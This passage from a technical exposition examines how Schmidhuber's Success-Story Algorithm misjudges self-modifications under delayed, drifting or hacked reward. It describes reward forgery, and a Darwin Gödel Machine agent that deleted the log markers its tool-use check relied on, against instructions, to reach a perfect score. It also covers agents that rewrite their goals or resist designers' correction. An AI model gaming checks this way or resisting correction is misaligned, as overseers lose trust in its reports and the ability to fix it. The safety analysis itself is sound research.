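These methods can usually run both versions on the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. In an image-recognition experiment by Wu and colleagues, for example, the second change produced a network that scored 0.43 percentage points higher than the old one during development. On 25,000 random draws from a separate set of images, only the new network was right 401 times and only the old one 405 times. Wu and colleagues rejected the change. Because both networks were tested on the same images, a run of easy ones couldn't favour either network. Testing each network on a different random sample would have required about eleven times as many images for the same precision.

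The courier can't remove the effect of a busy week this way, and every trial takes some of her own time and earnings. In the example with a reward probability of 0.10, testing the harmful change for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 makes the result much more reliable, but the learner loses 100 units of reward on average instead of 10.

A statistical test alone can't remove this difficulty, because its error rate depends on assumptions about how the data arise. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on Wu and colleagues' error budget for an agent that produces much of its own data. Sengupta points out that most of the guarantees behind such systems assume that the learner doesn't influence its data, and leaves open whether they still hold when it does. With most of its methods switched on, the agent solved four more of 52 programming tasks with one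 language model and five more with another. But Sengupta left the test for edits to the agent's own code out of these runs because it took too long, so the results don't show how well that test works.

SSA's learner is always in this position, since its policy affects the situations it meets and the rewards it can get. It also can't collect more evidence about the old policy without giving up the new one. If the old policy earned only 85 rewards in 1,000 steps through bad luck, PACE could run it again and would probably get a result closer to 100, but SSA has to keep using the 85.

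## How deceptive, delayed and drifting reward misleads the test

SSA can also make mistakes when reward involves no chance. It uses the reward rate since a change to measure the change's value. This measure is wrong while the change's main effects are still to come, and whenever reward rises or falls for other reasons. It also can't distinguish reward for doing the task from reward the learner obtained some other way.

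In the examples below, undoing takes no time, and an SSA call sets a tag just before each change.

### Early gain, later loss

Suppose the courier stops ringing doorbells and leaves every parcel on the doorstep. She earns three times as much until the complaints come in, and then the depot stops giving her work.

For example, a learner earns 1 unit of reward per step until it makes a change at t = 100. It then earns 3 units per step for 100 steps and nothing after that. Its total reward is 100 at the change and 400 from t = 200 onward. After t = 200, the reward rate since the change is 300/(t − 100), and the lifetime average is 400/t. The rate since the change is higher until t = 400, when both equal 1. SSA therefore keeps the change for 200 steps after it stops bringing in reward, and calling SSA more often would not shorten this delay.

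At t = 400, the learner has exactly as much reward as it would have had without the change. SSA undoes the change only when the early gain is gone.

Newer changes fare worse. If SSA runs every 100 steps, a change made at t = 200 has to beat the 3 units per step of the previous interval. Suppose the depot gives the courier work whenever she rings doorbells and none when she doesn't. At t = 200, she makes a new rule that cancels the doorstep rule, and her earnings return to 1 per step. At t = 300, SSA undoes the new rule because 1 is less than 3, and she goes back to leaving parcels on doorsteps. The 100 units she earned by ringing doorbells count in favor of the doorstep rule, which now survives until t = 500:

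| Change at t = 200 | Reward per step after it | SSA at t = 300 | SSA undoes the doorstep rule at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | 0 | Undoes it | t = 400 |
| Restores the old earnings | 1 | Undoes it | t = 500 |
| Doubles the old earnings | 2 | Undoes it | t = 600 |

Schmidhuber pointed out in 1995 that the machine can reverse a mistake by making new changes, but here SSA undoes the correction unless it brings more reward than the mistake did at its best.

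SSA may also undo the doorstep rule too late, since the depot may have hired someone else by then. If the old rule now earns nothing, the lifetime average falls from 1 at t = 400 to 0.5 at t = 800. Until then, SSA will reject a new way of working that earns 0.5 per step, although this is better than nothing, because the average still includes the reward from before the damage.

### Early cost, later gain

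Now suppose the courier takes a course in riding a cargo bike. She earns nothing for 100 hours and 2 units an hour after that. If the change comes at t = 100, the reward rate since then is

2(t − 200)/(t − 100)

from t = 200 onwards. It reaches the old rate of 1 at t = 300, which is still a tie, so any SSA call up to that moment undoes the change. By t = 1,000, the learner would have had 1,700 units with the change, compared with 1,000 without it.

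Schmidhuber answers that the policy can learn to postpone its evaluation. In the 1995 machine, this means leaving the self-modification program open for more than 200 steps, or about 63 instructions at the speed of the writing task. If EndSelfMod has its starting probability of 1/19 at each draw, a program stays open that long only about 3% of the time. This rises to 53% if the machine has learned to lower the probability to 0.01, and to 94% at the minimum of 0.001.

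A lower probability of EndSelfMod is hard to learn because SSA can credit it with the benefits of slow investments only after one of those investments has survived. Until then, the lower probability has to survive for some other reason, such as luck or a helpful change in the same block.

Waiting before judging a change also loses reward, because there is no way to tell in advance which changes need the extra time. Suppose that 19 out of 20 changes halve the reward and only one resembles the cargo bike. If the learner waits 200 steps each time, it loses 100 units to each bad change, or 1,900 in all. It loses another 100 units to the good change before that change starts to increase the reward. The learner breaks even about 2,100 steps after making the good change. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the learner's life is long enough, and its length may be unknown.

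### A countdown that can stall

The countdown in the self-modifying machine of 1997 counts non-zero rewards instead of time. This helps with the cargo bike at first, since no test can take place during the 100 steps without reward. But the only possible numbers are 0 to 6, so EndSelfMod can't set the countdown to more than 6 rewards. If the machine draws EndSelfMod straight after the change and then receives one reward of 2 per step, the sixth reward arrives at t = 206. The rate since the change is then 12/106, or about 0.11, so SSA undoes the change, which would have needed 101 rewards to pass. The machine can still protect the change by delaying EndSelfMod, as in 1995.

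The countdown can also last too long, because it stalls if a change stops all reward. If the courier in the doorstep example starts a countdown after t = 200, no more fees arrive to end it, so the test that would have undone the rule at t = 400 never takes place. She can't correct the rule herself either, because IncProb has no effect during a countdown. Schmidhuber and colleagues note that self-modifications can "temporarily protect" the learner from evaluation, but here the protection lasts until new reward arrives.

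Because no probability can fall below 0.001, the machine will eventually earn rewards again by chance, as long as the environment still rewards the right actions. How long this takes depends on how many of the probabilities it needs have fallen to that minimum. If only one has, and the others are nearly 1, earning five rewards takes about 5,000 attempts. If three have, it takes about five billion, while the entire experiment with arithmetical functions lasted 940 million instructions. If the depot has closed its account, no action will earn a reward, so the minimum doesn't help.

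In practice, the small size of the changes gave the 1997 machine more protection. IncProb raises a probability by only 15% before rescaling the others. In a well-trained program cell, a wrong value has a probability of about 0.001, and raising this to one half takes 50 IncProb instructions aimed at the same value. A single block is very unlikely to contain that many. Other learning methods may lack this protection, since one training procedure can change a whole neural network.

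A time limit would keep the countdown from stalling indefinitely, but someone would have to choose the limit in advance, which Schmidhuber and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Reward that rises or falls by itself

Suppose that total reward grows as R(t) = t², whatever the learner does. The reward rate since an earlier time a is then

(t² − a²)/(t − a) = t + a.

If reward rises over time whatever the learner does, the average reward rate is higher since a later tag than since an earlier one. Every tag then passes every test, and SSA keeps changes that achieved nothing. For example, if SSA is called at t = 100, 200 and 300, when total reward is 10,000, 40,000 and 90,000, the average rates over the three intervals are 100, 300 and 500.

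Such an environment also protects harmful changes. If a change at t = 100 halves all later reward, the learner still receives an average of 150 units per step over the next 100 steps, compared with 100 before. When tested at t = 200, a change made at t = 100 passes unless it has destroyed at least two thirds of the later reward. At t = 1,000, that threshold rises to ten elevenths, or about 91%. More data usually helps against random variation, but here it makes the error worse.

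When reward shrinks steadily, SSA makes the opposite mistake and undoes changes that help. Suppose the learner would receive 100 units in its first 100 steps, 90 in the next 100, then 81, and so on. A change at t = 100 that raises its reward by 10% gives it 99 units instead of 90, but SSA undoes the change because 99 is less than 100. If the change raises reward by 20%, the learner receives 108, 97.2 and about 87.5 units in the next three intervals. The change passes the test at t = 200 and t = 300, but SSA undoes it at t = 400 because the average over the three intervals is 97.6, which is less than 100.

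Schmidhuber and colleagues write that SSA "does not make much sense" in "unfriendly" environments, where reward keeps falling. They say true success stories are possible only in "friendly", regular environments that let the learner speed up its reward in the long term. Their list of limitations has no similar warning about reward that rises by itself. Such reward is more deceptive than falling reward, which at least leaves an empty stack to show that something is wrong.

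Regular ups and downs in reward are enough to mislead the test. Suppose the learner earns 1 unit per step for 100 steps, then 3 per step for the next 100, and keeps alternating. A change at t = 100 comes at the end of a poor period. The long-run average is 2 per step, so SSA will keep this change forever even if it cuts the learner's reward by almost half. A change at t = 200 comes at the end of a good period, and has to more than triple the learner's reward to pass a test at t = 300. Similarly, a courier who revises her notebook every January may end up with very different rules from one who revises hers every July, even if their ideas are equally good.

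### When the task changes

A change of task can have the same effect as a fall in reward. According to Schmidhuber, SSA will then undo all of the learner's changes only if the strategies developed for the first task are useless for the second.

But SSA can also undo changes just because the second task gives less reward, as in the earlier example with tasks A and B. This can happen even if a change helps on both tasks. Suppose the learner receives 1 unit of reward per step until t = 100, then makes a change that doubles its reward. At t = 200, the task switches to one where the learner receives 0.5 per step with the change and would receive 0.1 without it. By t = 400, it has received 300 units in the 300 steps since the change, an average of 1 per step, which is no better than before the change. SSA therefore undoes the change, and reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per step, even though the change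 multiplied reward by five on the new task and only by two on the old one.

Bossens's task-specific reward rates are meant for cases like this. Schmidhuber himself suggested in 1995 that a teacher be treated as part of the environment. The teacher can signal to the learner when the task changes, but the learner must first discover that the signal is useful, much as children have to learn to interpret the sounds their parents make. The teacher can also influence how the environment generates reward. In the example, multiplying all rewards on the new task by four would bring the learner's reward back to 2 per step, and the change would survive. To do this, the teacher must know how much reward good performance on each task should bring.

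In the 1997 arithmetical experiment, the experimenters made the next function more likely to appear whenever the machine improved. An improvement could therefore make later reward harder to earn, which would count against the improvement in later tests. The experimenters introduced each function gradually, which probably kept the drops in reward small enough for useful changes to survive.

### Reward without the task

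SSA evaluates changes only by total reward. If a change lets the learner raise this total without doing what its designers wanted, SSA will keep it.

Suppose the courier earns 1 unit an hour until t = 100. She then discovers that the delivery app pays for any parcel she marks as delivered, and starts earning 10 units an hour by marking parcels that don't exist. This new rule passes every test. If she later returns to real deliveries, SSA undoes that change because it cuts her reward from 10 units an hour to 1.

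Fixing the app doesn't quickly remove the rule. At t = 200, when the company fixes the app, her total is 1,100. Suppose she keeps marking imaginary parcels out of habit, which leaves her time for only 0.9 units of real work an hour. Because of the 1,000 units she earned by cheating, the rate since the rule stays above 1 until t = 9,200. The company could take the money back. A negative reward of 900 at t = 200 would reduce her total to 200, and the next test would undo the rule. Anyone who uses SSA therefore has to cancel the reward for cheating as well as prevent further cheating.

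The learner can't alter the undoing loop, but this protects the test only if the learner can't alter the loop's data either. In the 1995 writing task, the environment puts each reward into an input cell, which is in the part of memory that the machine's own instructions can overwrite. If a programmer computed the total reward by reading this cell, the machine could forge its reward with a single instruction that copies a large number into the cell.

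A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that self-modifying programs do find such openings. Zhang and colleagues wanted their coding agents to stop falsely reporting that they had used tools. When its input became very long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, although it had run nothing. To detect this, they had the agent's code put markers in its log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool.

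Each agent attempted three programming tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each. It got up to 1 point for avoiding invented tool use and, if none appeared in the log, up to 1 more for using tools in all of its calls to the model. Its final score was its average over the tasks.

The run lasted 150 rounds and produced two leading agents. One scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved how the agent recorded its tool use, then tried various remedies, such as deleting invented results from the text. The other got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers the check relied on from its log, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still report tool use that never happened, but the check no longer detected it.

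The second agent would also have done better under SSA if reward had depended on this score. The result also suggests that cheating can be easier to discover than a real solution, although this is a single run. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code, so hiding it helped but didn't prevent gaming.

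In their discussion of safety, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such a system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. SSA already has a fixed part that evaluates changes, and so did this experiment. The agent defeated the check without altering it, by changing the code that produced the evidence the check used. People noticed this when they read the modification.

### When a self-modifying agent keeps its goal

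An agent that can rewrite itself might also replace its goal with an easier one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when it would do so. In their model, the agent's utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1. With every action, the agent may also choose its policy or utility function for the next step. It adds up the expected values of all future steps, multiplying each value by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, once for every step of delay. The highest possible sum is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

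Their example is a chess program that receives rewards for winning and finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can change its utility function to one that always gives the value 1. Suppose that good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, and that a program with nothing left to play for would earn 0.1. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it judges the future:

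| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Value with the old goal | Value with the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | 5 | About 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing well either way, so it is indifferent and may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that its future self would lose at chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions according to the original goal.

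This result concerns changes to the goal, not to the reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The courier's imaginary parcels are the same kind of tampering. She still wants a higher total in the app, and cheating gives her one.

SSA protects the learner's goal more simply, by keeping the comparison of reward rates outside the policy, so the learner doesn't need to foresee anything. But if a programmer let the policy change how the total reward is calculated, SSA would compare totals calculated the new way with totals calculated the old way, and would keep any change that inflated the total. The learner would then inflate its own reward as a hedonistic agent does, but without having planned to.

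Preserving a goal also has drawbacks if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. The agent may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected utility. A learner with SSA can't stop exploring completely if its instructions have a minimum probability.

The proof also requires an agent that always chooses the best action by its own estimate. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that fall slightly short. If the agent's first choice is within ε of the best possible value, its expected loss of future value, measured from step t onwards, can be as large as

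ε/γ^(t−1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, this limit reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67. The reason is that the agent discounts later losses. Seen from the first step, losing everything from step 67 onwards counts for less than 0.01, so the agent may accept a modification that leads to it. An agent that stays within the same margin at every step and can't modify itself never loses more than 0.01, whatever the step from which one measures.

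Errors in the agent's knowledge are less dangerous in this model. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit doesn't grow with time. Tětek and colleagues stress that their results describe the worst case, so not every imperfect agent will deteriorate so badly.

The dangerous modifications in their model resemble the courier's doorstep rule because the harm comes late. A discounting agent may foresee the harm but give it almost no weight. SSA doesn't discount, so every step without reward counts in full, but only after it has happened.
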